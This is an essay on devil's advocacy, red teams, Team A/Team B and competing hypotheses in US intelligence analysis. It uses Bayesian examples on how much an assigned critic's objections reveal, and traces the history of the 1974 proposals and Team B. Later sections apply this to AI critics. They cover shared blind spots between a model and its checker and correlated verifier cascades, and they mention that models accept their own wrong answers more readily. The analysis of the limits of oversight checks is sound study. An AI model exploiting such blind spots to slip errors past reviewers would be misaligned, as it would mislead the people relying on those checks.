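# Devil's advocacy and red teaming in intelligence analysis as a precedent for AI critics

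## What assigned dissent is and where AI critics come in

Devil's advocacy is the practice of assigning someone to argue against a conclusion that a group holds or is about to adopt. The name comes from a post in the Roman Catholic Church that Pope Sixtus V created in the late sixteenth century (Marchio, 2023, *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*). Its holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. Intelligence services took up the idea in the twentieth century. They also took up red teaming, in which a group thinks as an adversary would, or challenges a plan or judgement from outside the team that made it. More recently, researchers and software developers have given the same job to AI systems. An AI critic is an AI system assigned to find faults in a conclusion, whoever or whatever produced it.

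Criticism of this kind can change how people think, for instance by sending them back to evidence they had skimmed. It can also change what they conclude and make them right more often. The first two effects do not guarantee the third, because a critic can make an analyst think harder and still talk them out of a correct conclusion.

### How an intelligence assessment is made

An assessment starts with a question that a decision-maker needs answered. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's training handbook, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), separates questions of fact, which have one correct answer, from questions of judgement, which make up most of the work. Collectors supply reports from human sources, satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted signals, technical measurements, and open-source material such as the foreign press. Analysts then check the source and the information separately, because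 an excellent source can pass on a poor third-hand story. They also have to watch for circular reporting, in which one claim comes back through several channels and looks like corroboration.

An analyst forms a judgement from this material, drafts a paper and sends it to colleagues who cover neighbouring subjects, which analysts call coordination. The resulting conclusion, which the service is about to report, is the mainline judgement. It goes at the top of the paper, since busy readers may read nothing else, along with two expressions of doubt. *Likelihood* describes how probable the event is. *Written Reports and Verbal Briefings*, a textbook chapter on security analysis, gives the official US scale, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. *Confidence* describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement, and analysts state it as low,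 moderate or high.

*In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) republished an essay on analytic failure by Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher. Davis thought coordination usually improves a draft, but he had also seen it remove the correct answer. Some months before the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a CIA analyst circulated a draft arguing that the familiar obstacles to German reunification no longer kept the issue off the agenda. Colleagues each asked for small changes to avoid overstatement or misreading. A senior reviewer then cut nearly all of the argument from the paper's key judgements. Everyone involved was well informed and meant well, but their edits removed the disagreement, so the final paper agreed with prevailing opinion.

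Many analysts can agree and still be wrong if they all start from the same assumption. Sherman Kent, who ran the US estimates office in 1962, reckoned that at least a thousand intelligence professionals contributed, directly or indirectly, to the judgement that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba. Davis relates that in 2002 a CIA weapons analyst assumed Iraq had banned weapons because the principal analysts had said so, and examined the evidence on one suspected weapon system expecting that a case could be made. A reader who saw the weapons analyst agree with the principal analysts would have counted two opinions, when the weapons analyst had in substance only looked for support for theirs.

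Davis thought expertise made this worse. An expert's mental model of a country is usually right, because events usually continue as before, so the expert has more to unlearn when something changes.

### The devil's advocacy procedure

Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures meant to expose an analyst's assumptions and alternatives. According to the US National Academies, former intelligence officers devised most of them, drawing on the work of Richards Heuer, to counter the habit of looking for evidence that supports a hypothesis instead of evidence that might disprove it. The US government's standard short guide, *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), contains twelve. Devil's advocacy is the one meant for challenging a single, strongly held view. *Devil's Advocacy*, an online summary of the method, recommends it when a group has worked on an issue for a long time or when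 a service must get the answer right.

Suppose a service is about to report, with high confidence, that the fictional republic of Marovia is very likely to keep its ceasefire with a neighbour through the winter. A manager appoints a devil's advocate, who works through the *Primer*'s steps:

1. *Outline the mainline judgement, its key assumptions and its evidence.* The evidence is a source in the president's office who says the president wants peace, low fuel imports, and three reports of soldiers going home on leave.
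2. *Select the assumptions, stated or unstated, that look most open to challenge.* The advocate picks one that the draft never mentions: that the army does what the president orders.
3. *Review the information for doubtful validity, possible deception and major gaps.* All three reports of leave turn out to come from one newspaper, which the defence ministry controls. Nobody has seen imagery of the northern supply depots for six weeks.
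4. *Highlight evidence that could support a different hypothesis.* The general commanding the northern corps has ordered two field hospitals. The team had read this as routine replacement.
5. *Present the findings to the group.*
6. *If the flaws are serious, consider a separate paper that argues for a different conclusion.* Here it would argue that the northern corps will attack without the president's approval.
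7. *Label any such paper as devil's advocacy, and state the official view in it,* so that no reader mistakes the exercise for the service's position.

The analysts may become more confident in their judgement, may keep it but find areas that need more work, or may have to change it or hedge it heavily. The Marovia team might keep "very likely", lower its confidence from high to moderate, and ask for new imagery of the depots. That would be a respectable result by Davis's standard. He wrote that analysts usually keep their original judgement after such an exercise, and that the exercise has still served well if it made them reassess the argument first. But this standard is very easy to meet, and a review that leaves the judgement unchanged looks much the same whether the judgement was sound or the advocate missed the flaw.

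In the US Army's *RT Handbook v6*, the devil's advocate starts with a fixed conclusion. The advocate has to prove the opposite of a stated belief, first from the existing evidence, including whatever the team ignored, and then from new evidence. The *Primer* leaves the outcome open, because its advocate looks for weak points and may find few.

### Red teams, Team A/Team B and competing hypotheses

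The names of devil's advocacy and three related techniques are often used interchangeably. A red team in the narrow sense works out what we would do in an opponent's position, with their fears and their information. The Army handbook recommends using one where an assessment contains strong judgements about an adversary's behaviour, to correct the tendency to treat the adversary as a textbook rational actor. In the Cuban case, CIA analysts learned afterwards that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had thought it less risky to defy American warnings than to refuse his military's demand that he reduce the US nuclear advantage. A devil's advocate could have attacked the estimate's evidence without working out how Khrushchev weighed those risks.

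The term "red teaming" has since spread to almost any organised challenge. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes it as a set of fast, simple techniques for countering cognitive bias at every level of an organisation, and the U.S. Fire Administration's *Red Team Thinking Workbook* (2023) teaches fire officers to use it to test their plans.

Team A/Team B analysis, named after a 1976 exercise on Soviet forces, requires at least two existing rival views. Each team builds the best case for one view from the same information, the teams rebut each other aloud, and a jury of peers questions both and recommends further research. The method takes far more of analysts' time than devil's advocacy. It also puts both positions on an equal footing, whereas a devil's advocate argues against a view the institution already supports.

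An analyst can use analysis of competing hypotheses without an opponent. The analyst lists every plausible hypothesis across the top of a grid and every significant piece of evidence down the side, marks each piece as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method is valuable because it makes the analyst compare each piece of evidence with all the hypotheses. In the Marovian case, the report that the president wants peace counts against an attack on his orders. But it fits a lasting ceasefire and a rogue attack by the northern corps equally well, so it cannot help to choose between those two, however reliable the source. Analysts who ask only whether each report supports the mainline judgement will count this one in its favour and miss that. Finally, the analyst checks how much the result depends on a few items that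 might be false, and considers what evidence is missing that should exist if a hypothesis were true.

In AI development, "red teaming" usually means attacking an AI model with hostile or misleading requests to find out whether it will produce dangerous instructions, leak private data or behave unsafely in some other way. This differs from using an AI critic, where the AI does the criticising and its target is a conclusion.

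### Assigned and genuine dissent

*Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality* (Stevens and Cohen, 2020) describes a devil's advocate as a cooperative arguer who takes the role of an opponent for the sake of the argument. Objections raised in that role are assigned dissent, whereas genuine dissent comes from a person who believes the objection. The 1989 draft on Germany was genuine dissent, and it was edited for that reason. US officials recognized the difference as early as January 1974, three months after the surprise Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, when General Daniel Graham proposed adding a devil's advocate's "artificial" dissent to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. Marchio reports that this dissent would go in an annex and be labeled as such.

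Assigned dissent and sincere dissent can use identical words, but they differ in what the listener knows about the speaker's reason for objecting. Experiments have mostly found that assigned dissent stimulates less thought. An AI system instructed to object provides assigned dissent.

To test whether either kind makes a group more accurate, researchers need problems with known answers, and the answers to real intelligence questions seldom become known in time. Psychologists therefore often use a hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only if its members share facts that each holds alone. For example, three analysts might have to say whether a smuggler's ship will dock at the north port or the south port, based on five facts of equal weight. Two facts favour the north port, and all three analysts know both. The other three favour the south port, and each analyst knows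 a different one.

Every analyst therefore sees two facts for the north port and one for the south, and all three start the meeting favoring the north. Together, they have three facts for the south and two for the north. If they compare conclusions, or talk mostly about the facts they have in common, they will become more confident in the wrong answer. If one of them acts as devil's advocate and argues for the south port, that analyst has only one private fact to offer, but the argument helps if it prompts the other two to mention theirs.

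### Who wrote the conclusion, and who criticises it

Most AI critics are language models, which are computer programs trained on an enormous quantity of text to predict what text comes next. Developers train them further to follow instructions and answer questions. A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the instructions, any documents the user has supplied, and the answer so far. A user may be able to turn such a model into a critic just by asking it to find the faults in a piece of work. The same model will write the case for or against a conclusion, depending on the request.

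The value of an AI's criticism depends partly on where the conclusion came from. In the simplest arrangement, a person reaches a conclusion and an AI criticises it. For example, CrimeLine's legal tool *Ask Devils Advocate* (2026) takes a lawyer's draft submission, cites the strongest contrary authority against each proposition, and closes with the three points an opponent is most likely to raise. It also confirms the sound points, on the ground that "a false weakness is as dangerous as a missed one". In this arrangement, the author and the critic have different backgrounds, and the author can go back to sources the critic has never seen.

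An AI can also criticise another AI's conclusion. The critic may be faster and more thorough than any human reviewer, but two models trained on much the same text may have picked up the same false beliefs. A shared error is a mistake that the critic misses for the same reason the other AI made it.

The hardest case is an AI that criticises a conclusion it helped to produce, because its review can repeat the errors in its draft for several reasons. If the model learned something false in training, it still has that false belief when it reviews the draft. If drafting and review happen in the same conversation, the model's earlier reasoning is part of the text from which it predicts, much as the Iraq weapons analyst worked within a frame that the principal analysts had set. A fresh conversation removes that earlier reasoning but does not correct what the model learned in training.

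Starting a fresh conversation or using a different model doesn't help if the AI also selected the evidence. Suppose the Marovia team had asked an AI to condense four hundred reports into two pages, and it had left out the field hospitals as routine. A critic that reads only those two pages can question the newspaper, the missing imagery and the president's control of the army, but neither it nor an analyst who has read only the summary can raise the field hospitals. If the critic finds no serious fault, the analyst may take that as a second opinion, even though the draft and the review both rest on the same unchecked selection.

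## What an objection from an assigned critic can tell you

An objection is a sign of error only if the critic objects more often to wrong judgements than to right ones. A devil's advocate objects because someone assigned the job, so an analyst may learn nothing from the fact that the advocate objected, even when the fault the advocate names is important. We can use probability theory to work out how much evidence the act of objecting and the named fault each provide. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative, except where a named author supplies them.

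### Objections and silence as evidence

Bayes' rule is the arithmetic for revising an opinion when new evidence arrives. Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, described tests of the rule at the CIA, where he was then an analyst. In words, the revised odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. In symbols:

R = P × L

P is the odds before the evidence and R is the odds after it. L, the likelihood ratio, is the chance of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the rival hypothesis is true. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops are twice as likely to deploy to a border if war is imminent as if it is not. L is therefore 2, so seeing the deployment doubles the odds of war. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses has an L of 1 and does not change the odds.

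Suppose a mainline judgement has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, which is odds of 1 to 4. A devil's advocate who always objects will do so whether the judgement is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio L is therefore 1, and the judgement still has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong after the objection. A reader who loses confidence merely because the advocate objected has made a mistake.

A critic who may stay silent can tell the reader more than one who must always object. Suppose the critic objects to 60 per cent of wrong judgements and 10 per cent of right ones. If 20 of 100 judgements are wrong, the critic objects to 12 of those and to 8 of the 80 right ones. So 12 of the 20 objections concern wrong judgements, and an objection raises the chance of error from 20 to 60 per cent. The formula gives the same result, since L is 6 and odds of error of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4. The critic stays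 silent on 8 wrong judgements and 72 right ones, so silence lowers the chance of error to 8 in 80, or 10 per cent.

How much an objection tells you depends on how often the critic objects to right judgements as well as wrong ones. If the critic objected to 60 per cent of wrong judgements and 50 per cent of right ones, an objection would raise the chance of error only to 23 per cent, although the critic would catch just as many errors. An objection can raise doubt only if silence would have lowered it. If a manager requires a critic to find fault with every draft, or a developer instructs an AI critic to do so, the critic can't stay silent, and the fact that it objected no longer helps to distinguish wrong judgements from right ones.

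### Why most warnings of rare events are false

Intelligence services most want a challenger when they might miss something rare and disastrous, such as a surprise attack. Even a good critic will usually be wrong in these cases because, as Zlotnick pointed out, the situation in a week will usually be much the same as it is today.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of attack in any week, and a critic warns before 80 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of quiet weeks. Over 1,000 weeks there will be about 10 attacks and 990 quiet weeks, so the critic will give about 8 true warnings and 99 false ones. This critic's L is 8, which is better than the 6 in the previous example, but the chance of attack after a warning is still only 7.5 per cent. For half the warnings to be true, the critic would have to warn in fewer than 1 per cent of quiet weeks.

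It may still be worth acting on such warnings. If precautions cost $1 million each time and prevent $100 million of damage when an attack comes, acting on all 107 warnings costs $107 million and prevents $800 million of damage. If they cost $20 million each time, the total is more than $2 billion and the policy loses money. The policy breaks even when the damage prevented per attack is about 13 times the cost of precautions per warning. This fits Davis's (2003) view that warning should aim to limit damage and that its success should not be measured by predictive accuracy.

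The calculation assumes that officials will treat the hundredth warning like the first. Davis thought they would not, because they remember warnings that came to nothing, and this can make them reject or delay action on a sound one. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, wrote that analysts risk blame for failing to warn if they are too cautious and criticism for "crying wolf" if they are not cautious enough. False warnings also use up money and attention that officials may need for a different threat. These problems have to be weighed against the harm from a missed attack, such as the Hamas attack of October 2023, which, as Marchio noted, Israeli intelligence apparently failed to anticipate.

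One senior policymaker complained to intelligence analysts, Davis's profession, that they had a bureaucratic need to warn in order to meet weekly deadlines and quotas. A quota forces the critic to warn in quiet weeks too. If the critic warns every week, a warning is equally likely whether or not there is a threat, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, L, is 1.

### What the objection says

A critic who always objects can still help by naming something the reader can check. In the Marovian example, the advocate would have argued against the ceasefire judgement whatever the evidence, so the team learns nothing from the fact that the advocate objected. But the advocate also pointed out that the northern corps had ordered two field hospitals. The team can find out whether the old hospitals were due for replacement. If they were not, the order is a reason to expect fighting, whatever the advocate's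 motives or record.

Checking matters because an advocate chooses which facts to mention. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an online essay on reasoning from Read the Sequences, describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have blue stamps. Both statements are true, since the law forbids the arguer to lie, but the arguer can leave out other signs. A buyer who can look at the box can weigh all the signs instead of only those that help the sale. An analyst who reads an advocate's paper without reading the underlying reports is like a buyer who can't look. Three awkward reports are much less worrying if the advocate found them among four hundred than if there were only five in total.

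Even without checking the advocate's case, a reader can learn something from how good it is. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoners Dilemma* says that if an article's argument is weaker than the reader expected, the reader should become less inclined to believe its claim. Similarly, a weak case from a capable advocate should make the reader more confident in the mainline judgement. Suppose an advocate always objects, producing a serious-looking case against 70 per cent of wrong judgements and 20 per cent of right ones, and only quibbles against the rest. If the judgement had a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, a serious-looking case raises that to 47 per cent and quibbles lower it to 9 per cent.

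The strength of an assigned critic's case tells the reader something about the draft only if the reader knows roughly how strong that critic's cases usually are, and if their strength depends on the draft's flaws. A skilled writer can make a quibble look serious. If a language model writes equally fluent and confident objections to every draft, the reader can't judge an objection by how it reads and has to check whether it is right.

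Checking objections takes time. Suppose an AI critic returns ten objections, of which one is sound, and the reader cannot tell them apart and has time to check three. The reader has a 30 per cent chance of checking the sound objection, and on average 2.7 of the three checked will be unsound. A longer list with the same proportion of sound objections does not help. With twenty objections, two of them sound, the chance of checking at least one sound objection is 28 per cent. If the critic could drop five of the nine unsound objections from the original ten and keep the sound one, the chance would rise to 60 per cent.

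The reader may also check an unsound objection and still accept it. If that happens one time in ten, a reader of 100 such lists will accept about 30 sound objections and 27 unsound ones, even if they recognise every sound objection they check.

Most readers will also not choose their three objections at random. Zlotnick observed that whether an analyst thinks a report is accurate depends on what the analyst already believes. Someone who doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles near Havana in 1962 may have done so because it seemed foolish for the Soviet Union to send any. Similarly, a reader who is confident in the mainline judgement will probably find the most damaging objection implausible and check milder ones instead. The chance of checking the sound objection could then be well below 30 per cent.

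### Errors the critic shares

The critic in the first example missed 40 per cent of errors, so 8 of the 20 wrong judgements in every 100 got through. If those misses happened by chance, for example through a lapse of attention, a second review will catch most of them.

Now suppose the critic cannot detect half of the 20 errors, because the critic and the author hold the same false belief or rely on the same incomplete summary. These 10 shared errors get through however carefully the critic reads. The critic also misses 40 per cent of the other 10, or 4 errors, so 14 get through in all. The table shows how many errors per 100 judgements survive repeated reviews.

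| Number of reviews | Critic with no blind spots | Critic blind to half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 10.6 |
| Many | Close to 0 | Close to 10 |

Shared error also makes a lack of objection less reassuring. If the partly blind critic objects to 10 per cent of right judgements, as before, it leaves 14 wrong judgements and 72 right ones without an objection. A judgement without an objection then has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong, but an analyst who believes the critic has no blind spots will put that chance at 10 per cent.

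Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives a more general model, for software that returns an AI's answer only if a series of checks all accept it. Han lets the chance of catching an error vary from one wrong answer to another. The errors that get past the early checks are then mostly the ones the checker tends to accept, so each later check removes a smaller share of the remaining errors. If every check had the same, independent chance of catching each error, the odds of a wrong answer would shrink by a constant factor with every check.

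The difference quickly becomes large. In Han's example, half of the answers are wrong initially, each check accepts 30 per cent of wrong answers on average, and two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 0.24 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong under the independent model, compared with 4.7 per cent under the correlated model. After ten checks, the figures are 0.0006 per cent and 1.8 per cent. The first check is equally useful in both models, but it is a mistake to assume that the tenth will be as useful as the first.

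This example contains no error that the checker is certain to miss. Han proves that such errors, where they exist, set a limit on reliability that no number of further checks can raise. The remedy is to change the kind of critic, such as by using a different family of models, a different source of evidence, or a tool that tests the answer directly. Suppose a second critic is also certain to miss half of the 20 errors, but its blind spots are unrelated to the first critic's. Only 5 errors are then certain to get past both. One review by each critic lets 9.8 errors through, compared with 11.6 for two reviews by the same critic, and repeated reviews by both can bring the number close to 5.

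The overlap occurs in AI systems. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. However, the blind spots measured in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) were largest when a cheap model checked a capable one.

### Davis's argument for challenge analysis

Davis's case for devil's advocacy starts from the fact that experts are usually right. In the essay that Bruce republished, Davis compared analysis based on an expert's mental model to a nuclear power plant, since both are very productive between meltdowns. Plant operators pay for redundant safeguards, and he thought intelligence services should do the same. Challenge analysis, his term for devil's advocacy and similar exercises, was extra insurance on issues that analysts "couldn't afford to get wrong". He called it "argument for argument's sake", meaning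 a rigorous review of the evidence and its gaps that starts from plausible but seemingly unlikely assumptions. It was mainly for other analysts, who would sometimes respond by collecting different information or changing their methods or level of confidence.

His choice of audience fits the probability model well. A policymaker who hears only that the devil's advocate disagreed learns nothing, but analysts can look up the reports the advocate cites and use the content of the objection.

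Davis also gave an example of an error that a challenger might have exposed. Ten years after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, a supervisor of CIA military analysts explained how they had missed it. They were alert to the possibility of war, but decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened they decided to wait for Y, then for Z, and by the time they saw Z the war had begun. Suppose the chance of war was 1 per cent at the start, and each sign was three times as likely before a war as at other times. Together the three signs would have raised the chance to 21 per cent. Analysts who judge each sign separately and find none decisive can miss this. Zlotnick cited research in which people were better at judging single items of evidence than at combining them, and an advocate could make the analysts combine them.

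The 21 per cent figure assumes that each sign adds something new, which may be false near the height of a crisis. Zlotnick described a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. By then, analysts have already concluded that the large country is applying heavy pressure. Troop movements are almost as likely in a bluff as in an invasion, so L is close to 1. An advocate who multiplied the odds for every threat, military alert and troop movement would count much the same evidence several times.

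The insurance argument is weaker where it relies on redundancy. A backup pump protects a power plant only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main pump. A devil's advocate from the same office, who has read the same reports and learned the same history of the country, may well miss the errors that matter most. Insurance also has drawbacks, and Davis's account leaves out one of them, which is that a challenge may overturn correct judgements.

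### Noise and overcorrection

A devil's advocate can talk a team out of a right answer. Suppose a team answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and reverses its answer whenever the critic objects. A critic who objects to 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones makes the team correct 12 errors and abandon 8 right answers, which raises its score to 84. A second critic objects at the same rates but cannot see half of the errors. This critic makes the team correct only 6 errors and still abandon 8 right answers, which lowers its score to 78. If the team judged every objection correctly, it would keep those 8 right answers and score 92 with the first critic and 86 with the second.

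Repeated criticism can make this worse. A service might publish a judgement only if the partly blind critic raises no objection in several separate reviews. The share of published judgements that are wrong would fall from 20 per cent to 16 per cent after one review and 15 per cent after two, then rise, reaching 26 per cent after ten. The share rises because each review holds back another tenth of the remaining right judgements, while the 10 errors that the critic cannot see always pass. More generally, Han's model shows that a checker that is better than chance on its first review can eventually do harm if some wrong answers nearly always pass and few right ones do.

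Overcorrection can also affect confidence. Suppose an analyst's "80 per cent" forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time. If a critic who always objects persuades the analyst to say "60 per cent" instead, the forecasts become less accurate, because the objections carried no information. If the forecasts had been right only 60 per cent of the time, the same change would have improved them. A general push towards doubt therefore helps overconfident people and harms those who are well calibrated or already too cautious.

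Many national security officials are overconfident. Jeffrey Friedman, in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), analysed more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements that the officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only about 60 per cent of the time. However, tests of intelligence analysts' forecasts have also found underconfidence, so a service would need to test its own analysts before deciding whether to encourage more doubt or less.

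Friedman also found that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. If a critic only makes everyone less sure, such training is an easier alternative. To be worth the extra effort, a critic has to raise more doubt about wrong judgements than about right ones. The direction of the challenge matters too, because Friedman's officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they too readily accepted false statements. An advocate who argues that an unlikely attack is coming may make this error worse, while one who questions a claim the officials have already accepted may help correct it.

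## What happened when intelligence services appointed dissenters

On the morning of 6 October 1973, CIA analysts wrote in their daily bulletin that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president. Both countries attacked Israel that day. William Colby had become Director of Central Intelligence a month earlier, which put him in charge of running the CIA and coordinating the other American intelligence services. Three weeks after the attack, he wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the services must somehow build in "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

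*Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, Marchio's 2026 history of American analytic reforms, uses declassified documents to trace what became of this idea. Kissinger thought the services had enough facts but misinterpreted them. If he was right, a critic might have prevented the failure, whereas more agents and satellites would not have. In December 1973 Colby's staff recommended a challenge mechanism outside the intelligence services. According to the covering memo, everyone wanted one, and the disagreement would be over the details.

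### The proposal of 1974

General Daniel Graham, who ran the staff that coordinated the services for Colby, began with trials. In January 1974 one of his officers played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts from across the services. By November the staff had used an experimental advocate three times, including on a paper about Soviet détente policy. Graham's main question after the first trial was how to make the role permanent. Marchio reports no comparison between these papers and papers written without an advocate, so the trials show that people could perform the role but provide very little evidence on whether it improved a judgement.

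Colby's staff asked its Product Review Division, which assessed the quality of finished reports, to design a permanent system. The division interviewed current and former managers of analysis and the national intelligence officers, senior officials responsible for estimates on particular regions or subjects. It chose them because the scheme would fail without their cooperation, but this meant that most of the evidence came from people whose own work the advocate would criticise.

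The division first suggested that the problem might have grown because the services had recently lost their Office of National Estimates. The office's board used to question every estimate before it went out, with one or more members acting in effect as devil's advocate. Analysts who spent most of their time on daily reporting now drafted the long-range estimates as well, which left fewer chances to include other views.

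The managers raised several objections to appointing an advocate:

- *Role-play drives people to extremes.* An advocate takes increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows that it is a performance.
- *Decision-makers cannot use a view that nobody holds.* One national intelligence officer asked whether policymakers should simply worry about the advocate's position, when the service had no basis for thinking it correct.
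- *There is no time.* Analysts had to prepare many papers for the National Security Council on very tight deadlines.
- *Challenge belongs with the people doing the work.* Drafters, their supervisors and colleagues in other agencies should question judgements at every step.

The objection about decision-makers is sound, but it does not apply to dissent meant for other analysts, the audience Davis had in mind. The objection about where challenge belongs is weaker than it looks, because colleagues were already supposed to question drafts in 1973, when the services failed, and in 1989, when the small edits Davis described removed a correct argument about German reunification.

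A former head of CIA analysis also cited George Ball, the State Department official who argued against American policy in Vietnam during the Johnson administration. The former head thought someone might play such a role once, but that it would not work in general. Ball's colleagues repeatedly dismissed his arguments. But Ball sincerely opposed the escalation, so his failure is poor evidence against artificial dissent. It may be better evidence that when everyone treats a sincere objector as the official devil's advocate, colleagues can attribute his objection to the role.

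Even the sceptics accepted a devil's advocate in some cases. The former head of analysis thought the idea had most merit where the less likely outcome would have very serious consequences for the United States. A former official of the abolished estimates office wanted estimates to commit to one judgement as firmly as the evidence allowed, with a separate worst-case analysis if being wrong would do great harm.

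The proposal, finished in November 1974, set out options ranging from an occasional ad hoc challenger, through a panel of three or four eminent people, to a new office as large as the whole national intelligence officer system. It noted that the options least likely to have a real impact were generally the most acceptable to managers. Managers may have been protecting themselves from criticism, or they may have been right that a strong challenger would be more trouble than it was worth. The interviews could not show which, because nobody had measured what an advocate added.

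### Shryock, Carver and Wilson

CIA's *Challenge Mechanism* (1974) is a sharp three-page reply from within the Product Review Division. The author's name has been removed, but Marchio attributes the memo to Richard Shryock, the division's chief. Shryock found the managers' comments persuasive and "a little frightening", because the managers seemed to believe that the people who produced intelligence were almost always right and should be left alone.

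He thought a challenger should help analysts with three occupational hazards that his division kept finding when it reviewed failures. Analysts tended to discount information that contradicted their long-held convictions, and individual doubts tended to disappear into the collective view. The third hazard, which he called "the current intelligence syndrome", was that analysts who concentrated on each day's reports lost sight of the larger pattern. He left aside the separate problem of presenting dissent to policymakers.

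Shryock also warned that challengers with the same knowledge, background and access as the analysts would inevitably have the same weaknesses. He preferred people from across the services who knew a subject but no longer worked on it daily, such as former Kremlin specialists, "old China hands", or a bright young case officer just back from abroad. They would need substantial knowledge to be credible, but their main contribution would be a different perspective.

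His scheme needed no new office. Anyone in the services could send a challenge memorandum to the producer of a report that they thought significantly misguided or weak. These memos would have been genuine dissent, and because nobody had to write one, each would have been some evidence of a fault in the report. But the scheme relied on people volunteering to criticise colleagues in writing, and the producer could ignore even a good memo.

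George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, replied in February 1975 with a memo called "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are, and that assuming so showed a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts. This objection misses the point of the proposal, since a service can test a judgement without assuming it is false. Carver did agree that papers needed particular care when they were nearly unanimous or when an error could be disastrous. He wanted the national intelligence officer responsible for the paper to make sure that debate had full scope, which would have left the challenge under the control of the official who managed the estimate.

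In July 1974 a Greek-sponsored coup in Cyprus led to a Turkish invasion. The intelligence services' own review, which Shryock sent to Colby in January 1975, attributed their failure to foresee critical events partly to a familiar assumption that reason would prevail, and recommended a system of devil's advocacy.

General Samuel Wilson, who had succeeded Graham, sent Colby a compromise in February. National intelligence officers would make sure that papers represented minority views, and would report the main disputes. Carver's office would appoint a devil's advocate when appropriate, normally only if a paper met one of three conditions:

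1. It was unusually significant for American interests and policies.
2. It contained clearly controversial judgements.
3. It made estimates that, if wrong, would probably have very important and adverse effects on American attitudes and policies.

The advocate would be a senior, experienced officer who worked on the paper from start to finish and also collected other people's dissent. If a mistake might do very serious damage, the advocate and the national intelligence officer would report in writing to Colby or the board of agency heads.

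The conditions about importance and harm fit the case for insuring against rare disasters. The condition about controversy is harder to defend, because a controversial paper already has critics. It would never have selected the estimates that worried Graham most, which passed unanimously year after year. Wilson's senior officer was also very different from Shryock's outsiders. A senior officer might get a hearing more easily than an outsider but would be more likely to share the assumptions under review.

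Marchio found no record that Colby decided anything in response, or that the board discussed it. Interest in devil's advocacy continued, but little new evidence for it appeared. In 1977 a CIA study reported that a devil's advocate had been "very useful" on one estimate, and advised reserving the technique for important subjects with substantial uncertainty and debate. In 1982 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which had taken over the estimates, asked a review panel about using devil's advocates more systematically. The panel described a mixed record, saw possible benefits, and suggested an experiment on one or two subjects, although Graham's staff had run three such experiments eight years earlier.

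In 1978, officials considered what would happen if they abolished the Strategic Warning Staff, a small group that looked for signs of attack. The prepared answer was that the staff served as a devil's advocate and as insurance against another Pearl Harbor. That may have been true, but people defending an office from abolition are not neutral judges of its value. The services closed their formal warning structure in 2011.

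### Team B

The most famous American exercise in organised dissent began outside the intelligence services. *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 1978) traces it to August 1975, when the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, asked President Ford for a "competitive analysis" of Soviet strategic weapons. The board thought the official estimates had understated Soviet progress. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, persuaded its members to wait for the next estimate, but they found weaknesses in that too and asked again in April 1976. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

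Team A consisted of the analysts who were already drafting the 1976 estimate of Soviet strategic forces. Team B was three panels of outsiders, which studied Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. The panels examined the data available to the government's analysts and wrote their own drafts, with only occasional contact between the sides. The two sides then met three times for formal argument.

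The Senate committee found real give-and-take on the technical questions in two of the panels and judged that both had clearly made a constructive contribution. Those panels worked without publicity, and few people remember them. "Team B" now usually means the panel on Soviet objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists among those present Paul Wolfowitz, who later became deputy defence secretary, and Graham, the general who had tried out devil's advocates in 1974.

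According to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives*, the panel's declassified report, the members were to independently examine the data behind the estimate and determine whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimate had concluded. A capable team can make a good case for many false propositions. Nobody asked the panel whether an equally good case could be made that Soviet aims were more modest, so even an excellent report could have answered only half the question.

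The Senate committee concluded that the panel's members represented only one segment of opinion and that this had "predetermined" the result. Under the agreement, they were to write alternatives to parts of the new estimate, but they spent much of their effort attacking much earlier ones. Marchio describes the result as a lengthy polemic meant to discredit the analysts. Someone leaked details to the press in what the committee called a garbled and one-sided form, and the leaked report became a weapon in the argument over détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union.

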